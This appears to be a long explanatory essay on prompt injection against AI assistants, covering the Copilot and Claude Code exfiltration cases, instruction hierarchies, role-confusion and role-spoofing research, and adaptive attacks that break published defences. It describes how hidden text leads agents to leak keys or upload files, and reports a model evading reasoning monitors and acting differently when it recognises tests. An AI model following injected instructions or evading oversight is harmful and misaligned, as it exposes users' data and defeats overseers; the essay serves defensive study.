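Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could read a user's incoming mail and shared documents and search the rest of the user's mail and files. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a hostile email or document could make Copilot run such a search with the user's access rights, without asking the user first. Copilot then wrote a link containing the results in invisible characters, and clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. In Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* (2024), Rehberger reports demonstrations with sales figures and login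 codes, but no theft by real attackers.

Christodorescu and colleagues find that three protections failed in this case: least privilege, complete mediation (checking every access against the policy), and secure information flow (keeping sensitive data from reaching places that should not have it). Least privilege clearly failed, because summarising one message did not require searching the whole mailbox. But people also use Copilot to find things in their mail, so removing search altogether would have removed much of Copilot's value.

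Rehberger reported part of the problem in January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. The full demonstration followed in February, and it had stopped working by July. Microsoft did not explain its fix. Copilot had apparently stopped displaying such links, but prompt injection was still possible.

Similar flaws have kept appearing in Microsoft's Copilot products. In May 2026 Willison described one in Copilot Cowork, which could email the user without approval. Those emails could contain images that leaked data when the user opened the message. In August the United Nations University (UNU) described the third major Copilot flaw that the security company Varonis had found that year. Microsoft fixed that flaw too, and neither Microsoft nor Varonis had evidence that anyone had exploited it.

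Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on a developer's own computer. It could read a project's files, including code written by strangers and settings files that held secret access keys, and run commands with the developer's permissions. It asked the developer before running many commands that might send data to an unknown address, but it ran others without asking. Text hidden in a code file could therefore make the assistant read the keys and send them away. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, traces the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a later version of the analysis by Christodorescu and colleagues, published in 2026, names ping, a command for testing network connections, as the one that let data out.

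Both versions of the analysis find failures of least privilege and secure information flow, but not of complete mediation. That seems right, since the runtime did compare the command with its list, but the list approved ping for any address when the risk depended on the address. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates it as high severity and notes that users with automatic updates received the fix automatically. In June 2026, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316 claude-code* (2026) recorded the same kind of mistake, a leak from Claude Code through a website that its page-fetching tool had approved in advance.

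Christodorescu and colleagues find that secure information flow failed in all eleven attacks and least privilege in at least six. They chose the cases to show a variety of faults, so the proportions can't be generalized to other attacks. But the cases do show that narrower permissions would not have addressed every fault. Some assistants needed the access they had, and the failure was in controlling where the data went next.

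### Why assistants get broad permissions anyway

Broad permissions make an assistant more useful. An assistant that can search all of a user's mail can answer questions about any of it, and Willison calls access to private data one of the most common purposes of tools. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a direct trade-off between giving an assistant more access, which improves its work, and following least privilege.

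Interrupting users for approval also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the program originally asked for approval before every file change and command, so developers could not start a large task and walk away. Some turned the checks off. Auto mode lets Claude make these decisions itself, with safeguards that examine actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that business customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes, though more active developers may have been more likely to adopt it.

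Approval prompts gave less protection than they appeared to. Anthropic found that users accepted 97% of them. In a test Willison describes, 1,053 paid developers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. People may look harder when their own files are at stake, but the result is a problem for the email assistant that has to send mail, because approval was the only OWASP repair left for it.

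In a separate test in July 2026, all 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode failed. Willison is still unsure how any such check could catch a malicious package listed in a project's ordinary setup instructions, since installing the listed packages is part of the agent's job. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Developers who do want narrow permissions often find that permissions are bundled together, as with the document extension that can also delete. *Authorization Architectures* cites research showing that servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) often run with broad access to the computer that hosts them. It is also hard to list in advance what an open-ended task will require.

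The supply of tools has grown quickly. Stein counted 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. They were offered through 19,388 servers, which are small programs that give assistants access to tools. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or act on something outside the assistant, and its labels agreed with those of human experts 81% of the time. Only 36% of the published tools act, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months.

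Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. The figures count installations, not use, and Stein treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. They also omit most of the ready-made connections that people add to chatbots. They therefore mainly show what developers are trying out and don't show how many tools a typical assistant has.

Tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer drove much of the shift. General-purpose tools, which include these and tools that run arbitrary code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. A browser tool reads pages written by strangers and can press buttons on sites where the user is logged in. It is both a source and an acting tool, so installing it alone creates a complete path.

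The number of servers that can make payments also rose, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein considers such narrow tools easier to govern, because a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and risk. A company can block it or require approval for each transfer. But a browser can also reach a payment page, though its permission may mention only browsing.

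## Why can the model not reliably tell whose instructions it is reading?

Tymshare's compiler treated whatever a customer entered for the debugging file as a file name, so the only open question was whether that customer was allowed to write to that file. When an assistant reads an email, it must first be settled whether a given sentence is a request and, if so, whose. The runtime has the answer on record because it fetched the email and put it into the context window, but the model has to work it out from the text.

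### What a database can guarantee

Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a website visitor's entry runs as a command. Programmers now prevent it with parameterised queries. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it, such as "find the account whose holder is ___", and passes the visitor's entry separately to fill the gap. If the visitor types a command, the database searches for an account holder with that name instead of running it. According to OWASP's *Query Parameterization*, the database can distinguish code from data "regardless of what user input is supplied".

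In the NCSC guidance of December 2025, David C argues that language models cannot guarantee a separation between instructions and data. A database carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. A language model reads everything as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses all the tokens so far to predict the next one. In his example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. Both instructions enter the model as tokens, and both can affect the score.

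This argument shows that nothing in the model guarantees the separation, but it doesn't rule out a model learning it. A program that predicts the next token can also learn that text inside a CV should not change the task. David C is inconsistent on this point, writing that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated but also that the risk "can't be mitigated". Experiments are needed to find out how well current models have learned the distinction.

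### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

Before a conversation reaches the model, software on the server adds role tags, which mark where each message starts and who sent it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, use five roles, including system, developer, user and assistant. The tags contain tokens reserved for this purpose. If a web page contains the same characters as a tag, a well-configured server turns them into ordinary tokens, so the page can't insert a real tag.

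A tag is only a label, and the model still has to learn what to do with it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, in which code can do anything. It proposed ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results, and training models to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict.

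"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In the first, the instructions fit together. A request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish was split into pieces at different ranks, and the model was trained to write the poem anyway. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and the model was trained to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked text. The training treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore. The model became much harder to mislead, even with some kinds of attack absent from the training, but it also sometimes refused harmless requests.

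OpenAI has since added a developer rank between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the i-th role allows, counting down from the system. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it can also follow every instruction ranked above it. Suppose a developer asks for answers under 50 words, the user asks for French, and a web page contains an instruction to write a 500-word essay. The model can write in French and stay under 50 words, so it does both. It can't also write 500 words, so it ignores the web page's instruction.

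Taken literally, this rule allows an instruction that adds to the task without contradicting it. For example, a user who asks for a summary of an email has not forbidden the assistant to forward it. OpenAI's explanation of the hierarchy adds that the model should ignore malicious instructions in tool output. To do that, the model has to recognise that the text came from a tool.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts, such as a rule never to reveal a certain number and a later message asking for it. A second model kept rewriting the later message to find a version that worked, and a short program graded each response. Over 16 tests, the share of responses that followed the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation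 and did not get better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages.

That is a large improvement for one round of training, but it is a different kind of protection from a parameterised query or a real kernel mode. A processor blocks a forbidden operation every time, however the programmer has written the code, whereas training only makes the wrong response less likely. Human testers still got the wrong response about one time in eight.

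### Role confusion

A trained model may fail because it identifies a command as coming from a web page but follows it anyway, or because it treats the command as the user's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined the internals of several models and found evidence for the second explanation.

Ye and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. To train the probes, they took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in each of five role tags. Since the passages were identical, a probe could learn only how the tags changed the activations. Real conversations would not have worked as training data, because users and tools write differently and the probe might have learned to recognise their styles instead of the tags. For any token, the trained probe gave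 a probability for each role. They call the probability of the user role "Userness".

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. With the correct tags, the probes classified this reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. Without tags, the average was 83%. With the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85% again, and the probability of the user role was only 2%. The probes were therefore responding to the style of the text, even though they had learned from tags alone.

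The test closest to prompt injection used 200 real conversations and four open-weight models. When user-written text appeared inside tool tags, its average Userness was still 76% to 88%, depending on the model. The probability of the tool role, the correct one, never exceeded 20%.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether this confusion predicts what an agent does. The agent had to summarise a web page that contained a request to upload a private file. They wrote 212 framings for the request, which varied in how strongly they suggested that the user was speaking. In 1,000 attempts, they used probes to measure the Userness of the request itself before the model produced any response. The agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

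A correlation like this could have another cause, since a framing may be persuasive for reasons unrelated to the user's identity, but Userness still predicted success after Ye and colleagues accounted for the role each framing claimed. A related experiment, in which the injected text imitated the model's own reasoning, gives more direct evidence. Rewording that text to remove the style but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument mattered very little, with absurd justifications working 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

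The probe results come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may differ. This kind of probe also detects only one sort of pattern, so a model might record the true tag in a form the probe misses. If so, that record did not prevent the uploads.

Models nevertheless resist many injections. Ye and colleagues argue that they do this by recognising familiar attacks, without correctly identifying the source. This would explain why a model can do well on a fixed set of known attacks but fail against an attacker who keeps changing the wording. It also means that better resistance can make a model less useful, because a model that has learned to treat every request to upload a file as an attack will treat the user's requests the same way.

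### Style, markers and position

Three studies from autumn 2026 also find that models use unreliable signs to judge who is speaking, but the studies differ on which signs matter most.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) separated style from structure by asking models whether a given snippet came from a tool. Some conversations combined a misleading style with correct tags, while others contained random text with imitation tags made of ordinary characters. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong when the style was misleading but failed on the imitation tags. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading style. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that style dominates therefore doesn't hold for every model.

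Attacks that combined both kinds of imitation, which Edelman and colleagues call role spoofing, worked on every model they tested. They compared how often each model carried out forbidden tasks when the user openly asked for them and when the same tasks appeared in a tool result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of them for the user and 29.7% from the tool result, so its refusals depended on the task and hardly at all on who asked. The older Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the two sources better, carrying out 34.8% for the user and 22.0% from the tool result. In a second test with harmless tasks, such as forwarding an email, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

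These figures are better evidence that models confuse sources than that attackers can take over a particular product. Edelman and colleagues tested models without safeguards that examine actions before they run, and let the attacker put any characters into the tool result, some of which a real tool might remove. Claude Code's auto mode has such safeguards, which may help explain why all 720 injection attempts failed when it was tested with a group of models that included Opus 5.

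If a server is badly configured, an imitation tag in a tool result can reach the model as a genuine special token. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a server that breaks the same characters into ordinary tokens. On three of four model families, the ordinary tokens reduced attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points. With Llama 3.1, for instance, one attack's success rate fell from about 98% to 40%. On the small model Qwen3-8B, the reduction was at most 8 points, apparently because the model could recognise the imitation by reasoning about its text. With reasoning suppressed, the reduction grew to 50 points.

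Special tokens therefore strongly influence these models, whereas Ye and colleagues found that style overrode the tags. Both findings can be true, because Zhan and colleagues measured what a false tag adds to an attack, while Ye and colleagues measured whether a true tag can correct a misleading style. A false tag may be enough to make a model treat a stranger's text as authoritative, even if a true tag can't stop it from trusting text that sounds like the user. The studies also used mostly different models, which may explain part of the difference.

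An instruction's position matters too, even when nobody is attacking. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that could not all be followed in one response. In one case, instructions from five sources, including the company running the assistant, the user and a tool result, each required a different style of capitalization and punctuation for data field names. Qwen3-8B followed the instruction in the tool result.

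Across almost 1.9 million replies, the order and placement of conflicting instructions often decided which one the model followed. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When they were in separate messages, models followed the first between 23% and 63% of the time. When a company policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model followed the later instructions in most cases, while the gpt-oss models followed the policy in most cases, at least when they acted. In tasks that involved using tools or writing files, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the real system message than when the same text was in a user message labeled as coming from the company. Models mentioned the conflict or expressed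 doubt in less than 3% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions.

In all four studies, something other than the true source influences which instruction the model follows. Edelman and colleagues point out that a network with two layers could apply the correct rule, which is to find the most recent special token and read the role written after it. They argue that ordinary training gives a model no reason to prefer this rule. In normal conversations, style, layout and special tokens all indicate the same speaker, so a model that relies on style does as well as one that relies on the tokens. An attacker can write text whose style or layout indicates a different speaker than the tokens do.

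### What the repairs achieved

If training data lack such cases, developers can add them. Edelman and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, which both kinds of imitation had completely fooled. Training against misleading style worked well on new examples of misleading style but helped only slightly with a few kinds of imitation tag. Training against imitation tags gave no protection against misleading style. They could see the cause in a much smaller model built for study. After training against misleading style, that model relied on the nearest role word, whether in a real tag or a false one, instead of the content of messages.

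Nobody has shown that training against both kinds together must fail. Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist all the attacks they describe, but expect that an attacker could then find another sign the model relies on.

Server software also has an option to keep special tokens out of tool results. Zhan and colleagues found 67 different configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In 33 of them, the option did not cover the tokens that mark tool output, which is where an assistant reads strangers' text. When they applied the defence fully and let an attacker adapt to it, the attacker's best success rate was within 2 to 12 percentage points of the rate with no defence. The repair is worth making because it takes little effort and stops the simplest form of the attack, but it doesn't stop a determined attacker.

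The best results came from detection. Edelman and colleagues trained probes to estimate whether the model was treating each token as tool output, then compared the estimate with the server's record of where the token came from. A mismatch indicates role spoofing. The probes separated attacks from normal text almost perfectly in a range of new tests, although they were trained on conversations of random tokens with no attacks. Asking the model who had written a passage also worked at first, but attackers could defeat that check by having the injected text tell the model how to answer.

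The probes need access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model would usually depend on the provider to run them. They also detect only impersonation. Text on a web page can lead an assistant to do something harmful without imitating another source, and the probe would correctly classify that text as coming from a tool.

### Building the separation into the model

A more ambitious approach is to change how the model represents text. A model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a long list of numbers, so the word "delete" normally gets the same vector in a user's request as in a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) gives each token one vector for instructions and another for data. The instruction vector is the usual one. To make the data vector, the software divides those numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a,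 b) becomes (−b, a).

An attacker who controls only the words of the email can't undo the rotation, because the software applies it based on where the text came from. In this respect ASIDE is closer to a parameterised query than role tags are. Zverev and colleagues added ASIDE to six existing models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on ordinary examples with no attacks. To measure separation, they put an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input and checked whether the model followed it only when it was in the instruction part. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for the same models with conventional markers, and usefulness changed little.

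With the rotation, attacks succeeded less often, but some still worked. Averaged over the six models, the success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of indirect injection and from 45% to 36% on a harder one. One of the older models did slightly worse on the harder test with the rotation than without it. To check that the rotation was responsible for the gains, Zverev and colleagues gave injected text the vectors of instructions, and the model followed it almost twice as often.

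An earlier design helps explain why the protection was incomplete. It added a learned offset to the vectors of data tokens, which, like ASIDE, made data and instructions perfectly distinguishable when they entered the model. In the later layers, they became about as hard to tell apart as in an ordinary model, and attacks worked about as well as before. ASIDE keeps the distinction clearer throughout the model. But in both designs, the software controls only the label, and the model learns from examples what to do with it, whereas in a database the program that receives the label also enforces it.

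ASIDE tested single exchanges in which the software already knew which text was instruction and which was data. That suits an email program that summarises messages. The text an assistant handles during a long task is harder to divide this way, because users sometimes want it to follow what it reads, such as a recipe or the installation steps in a document. A website never needs its database to run what a visitor types into the name field, so a parameterised query can forbid it without exception, but the same rule would prevent an assistant from doing part of its job.

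Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with controls outside the model. ASIDE could make those controls less likely to be needed, but these results don't justify leaving them out. The tests also used small models without safety training, so they don't show how much the rotation would help a leading model that already resists many attacks.

### People are fooled too

One objection is that people also judge by tone and claimed identity, and companies employ them anyway. In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering (manipulating people), and said prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) develops the comparison with the example of a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Customers sometimes lie to the worker, so the company's software limits refunds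 and flags suspicious messages.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that users can't be trained to avoid. This is a fair point about who should fix the problem, but a weaker argument that the two differ in kind, since developers can train models to resist manipulation, and OpenAI expects the most intelligent models to eventually do so better than people.

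In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that workers have several defences against such tricks that models lack. A worker knows what normally happens in the job, remembers who has been trustworthy, can ask a manager, and tends to stop when something feels wrong. They acknowledge that people are still fooled, and describe a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search employees. They consider current models far more gullible than people, but support this with examples, not a test of both on the same attacks. They also say that nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them.

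In the experiments on role confusion, models often treated text from a web page as something the user had just said, or as their own reasoning, even though the tags around it were correct. This is a different mistake from that of a clerk who believes a forged letter from head office, because the clerk is wrong about who wrote it but still knows that it is a letter.

Even if models were no worse than people at telling whose instructions they are reading, their inputs would still lack the fixed meaning that the inputs to Hardy's compiler had. Employers can't give a clerk's inputs a fixed meaning either, so they limit what the clerk can do alone. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an assistant as on a person in the same job. The assistant's controls may need to be stricter, because a con artist has to deceive each clerk separately, while wording that works on one copy of a model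 will probably work on many others.

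## If the model's decisions cannot be inspected, what can testing show?

Hardy's compiler had readable code and repeatable behaviour. Language models are much less readable and repeatable, so developers of assistants rely mostly on testing and can conclude less from each test.

### What a reviewer can list

A programmer reviewing Hardy's compiler could search the source code and list every instruction that opens a file. The code around each one would show when it runs and where the file name comes from. The list would be complete, since the compiler had no other way to open a file.

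For an assistant, a reviewer can draw up about half of this list. The runtime is ordinary software, so a search will find every tool and the line of code that runs it. The search won't show when the model will call a tool, because that depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. The model combines its weights with everything in the context window to produce each token. Nobody can read the weights and list the situations in which the model will call send_email, because nobody can point to a set of weights that holds a rule such as "send an email when the user asks for one".

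A model usually picks each token partly at random from the likeliest candidates, so the same prompt can lead to a tool call on one occasion and not on the next. Developers can switch off most of this randomness, which helps them reproduce a failure, but repeatability does less to help them prevent the next failure than it did with the compiler. The compiler treated every file name the same way, so an engineer who had tested a repair with BILL had good reason to expect the same result for any other file in the directory. A model may respond differently if a few words change, as Gemma 3 12B did in Mellafe Zuvic's tests. A test with one email is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when an attacker rewords it.

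### A trusted component that reads strangers' mail

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Security engineers try to keep it small and predictable. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that in most assistants the language model has become a central part of this base, although its behaviour is probabilistic and nobody can fully interpret it.

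Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with the NX ("no-execute") bit, a mark that a processor can put on a region of memory. If an attacker gets hostile code into a marked region disguised as data, the processor will not run it, whatever the code contains and however often the attacker tries. Operating systems can build further protections on top because the processor always blocks such code. The researchers ask what a defence would be worth if the NX bit worked only with some probability. Training a model never to do something gives only this kind of probabilistic guarantee.

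A check that correctly denies access 99% of the time still allows 1% of the requests it should block, and attackers can exploit those failures. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, although engineers can formally verify the security properties of some traditional components. And because a model turns text into continuous numbers, attackers can use search and optimisation to find harmless-looking inputs that make it break the policy.

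The 1% would matter less on its own. Encryption is probabilistic too, since anyone might guess a key by luck. People rely on it because they can calculate the odds in advance and no choice of guess improves them much. Nobody can calculate the odds for a model, and they depend on what the attacker writes. Christodorescu and colleagues also define the trusted computing base as something the attacker cannot influence. A model that reads a stranger's email does not meet that definition, even if it always gives the same response to the same text.

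They consider provable defences on such a base "challenging—perhaps impossible", and recommend correcting the model's decisions with outside information that doesn't depend on the model. Their example, SkillFence, uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. Quarkslab's repaired medical chatbot followed the same principle. Once the tool itself compared the patient number with the session, the model was no longer part of the trusted computing base for that decision, so its reliability no longer mattered there.

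### What interpretability adds

Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model and has produced useful detectors, such as the probes for role confusion. Another example is the activation classifiers that OpenAI added to the safeguards for GPT-5.6, which read the model's internal numbers to detect cyber abuse. Each detector checks for one thing its designers thought to look for, so it does not give a reviewer the missing half of the list.

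Interpretability can also help explain a decision after the model has made it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5.

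That is more than anyone could learn from the model's output alone, but it concerns existing transcripts and does not predict which future email will lead to a payment. The result also raises a doubt about testing itself, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. The audits covered the model's general behaviour, so the 43% can't be applied to tests of prompt injection, where awareness of being tested might make a model more careful or have no effect.

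Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitoring program can read it. Of a model's outputs, this reasoning looks most like readable code. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, warns that such monitoring has become less reliable. Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, though the company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

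A model that has mistaken a stranger's request for its user's is not hiding anything, so its reasoning may just describe carrying out what the user wants. A monitor could catch the mistake if it had a record of where the text came from, but could miss it if it checked only the reasoning.

### From a failure rate to a chance of failure

Without a list of dangerous situations, developers try attacks and count how many work. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one success is

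1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack on the model works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and in 300 attempts it is about 95%. A 1% error rate may be excellent for a program that sorts photographs, but it is poor for an assistant that holds payment credentials and reads incoming mail, because an attacker can send 300 emails for almost nothing.

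The calculation shows why a low success rate gives little comfort, but it assumes that attempts are independent, and attempts on a real model are not. Imagine 100 possible wordings of an attack, of which 99 never work and one always does. A tester who picks wordings at random will measure a 1% success rate, which depends on the choice of wordings as much as on the model. Somebody who sends one of the useless wordings 300 times will never succeed, although the formula gives a 95% chance of at least one success. Somebody who has found the wording that works will succeed every time, despite the 1% average.

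Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows the first of these effects. VentureBeat reported results from its system card for tests in which the model operated a computer through the graphical interface. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight, and success within 200 would have been practically certain, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards, so an average over both settings would have been misleading about each.

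The same lack of independence means that many users can suffer losses together. Suppose an attacker sends one message to 10,000 people whose assistants run on the same model. If each assistant had an independent 1% chance of obeying, about 100 would obey. But if the result depends mainly on the message's wording, nearly all of them could obey, or almost none. A company that insures itself against small, regular losses could then face all of them at once.

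### Attackers who adapt

Until late 2025, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it on a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) made results from such tests hard to accept. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers, which are testers or programs that revise an attack after seeing how the defence responds. For most of these defences, researchers had originally reported an attack success rate near zero (the rate is the share of test attacks in which the model does what the attacker wanted). The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

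Some of the twelve defences were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model, and others were meant to stop prompt injection. Two of the simplest defences against prompt injection, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, had some of the largest increases in attack success rate. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for assistants with tools, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. An automated search that adapted to each defence raised the success rate above 95% for both. People in an online competition also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

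More elaborate defences did little better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also tested four detectors, which are separate models that screen text for attacks. Three failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

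A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model makes the same tool call again, MELON concludes that the call came from injected text. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about its design, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the design. The higher figure is more relevant because MELON's design is public, and security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows how a system works.

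Testing against a fixed collection of attacks is misleading because the attacks are old. People wrote them to work against earlier models, and developers often build a defence using similar examples, so the defence may do well just by recognising those examples. Nasr and colleagues found that defences reporting near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

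Their attackers had large computing budgets and could see the detectors' confidence score for each attempt, advantages that a criminal might lack. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much it would cost. They point out that unlimited computing can also break encryption, but a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented processors is not secure in the same sense. Cost does matter to a company estimating its losses for next year, though, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. The rates for different defences can't be ranked, because they tested each defence with the test from its original paper.

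According to the study, withstanding a strong attack is necessary for a defence to be secure but not sufficient, because a stronger attack may exist. All an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Tymshare's engineers would have been in the same position without the source code. They could have tried a thousand file names and found no problem if BILL was not among them.

### Where the leading models stood in late 2026

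In the 2025 study, people were still better attackers than programs. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. A year later, attacks written by people had nearly stopped working on some models. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into assistants. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Google DeepMind, gives success rates below 1% for attacks carried over from these competitions to recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

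But replaying an attack from an earlier competition is a fixed test, however inventive the attack. Kurakin and colleagues therefore tested seven models with an automated adaptive attacker, itself built on a language model. They used 100 invented scenarios with a total of 249 tools, ranging from banking to recipes. In each scenario, the assistant has tools for the user's task and for something unrelated. For example, a user asks it to book a tutoring session, and it also has tools for tracking health. The attacker controls some text in the last tool result and succeeds if the assistant's next action is a specific unrelated call, in this example recording a set of blood-pressure and heart-rate readings.

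The target calls are deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to steal a password because the request looks like theft, even if it has completely misjudged who is asking. A harmless target gives it few such cues, so the test comes closer to measuring whether the model distinguishes the user's instructions from a stranger's. An attack counts as successful only if the model calls the right tool with exactly the right numbers and almost exactly the right text. A call unrelated to the user's request therefore counts as a failed attack if one number is wrong.

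Kurakin and colleagues count a model as resisting a scenario only if every attempt fails. The table gives the percentage of scenarios each model resisted, first against an attacker built on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash and then against one built on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest they tried. The largest budget was 320 queries per scenario.

| Model under attack | Older attacker, 150 queries | Strongest attacker, 150 queries | Strongest attacker, 320 queries |
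|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is far more resistant than the other models, and the older attacker failed against it in all 100 scenarios. So did two other attackers, built on Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Tests using only these three attackers would have found nothing wrong. Against a better attacker, the same model's measured resistance fell to 87%. An assistant that passes its tests at release may therefore become easier to attack when a more capable model becomes available.

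The results for Gemini 4 Argon also suggest that the attacker learned from earlier attempts. The model resisted 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and 66% at 320. If the scenarios had all been equally difficult and the attempts independent, it would have resisted about 74% at 320. With only 100 scenarios, chance could explain this gap. But differences in difficulty, like those in the tests of Opus 4.6, would have raised the expected figure above 74%, so the shortfall is at least a hint of learning.

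Hiding the model's reasoning from the attacker also helped. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacker based on Gemini 3.8 Flash in 92% of scenarios when the attacker could see Argon's reasoning, and in all of them when it could not. A model's reasoning can help an attacker as well as a monitor, so developers have a reason to show it to the monitor but not to the public.

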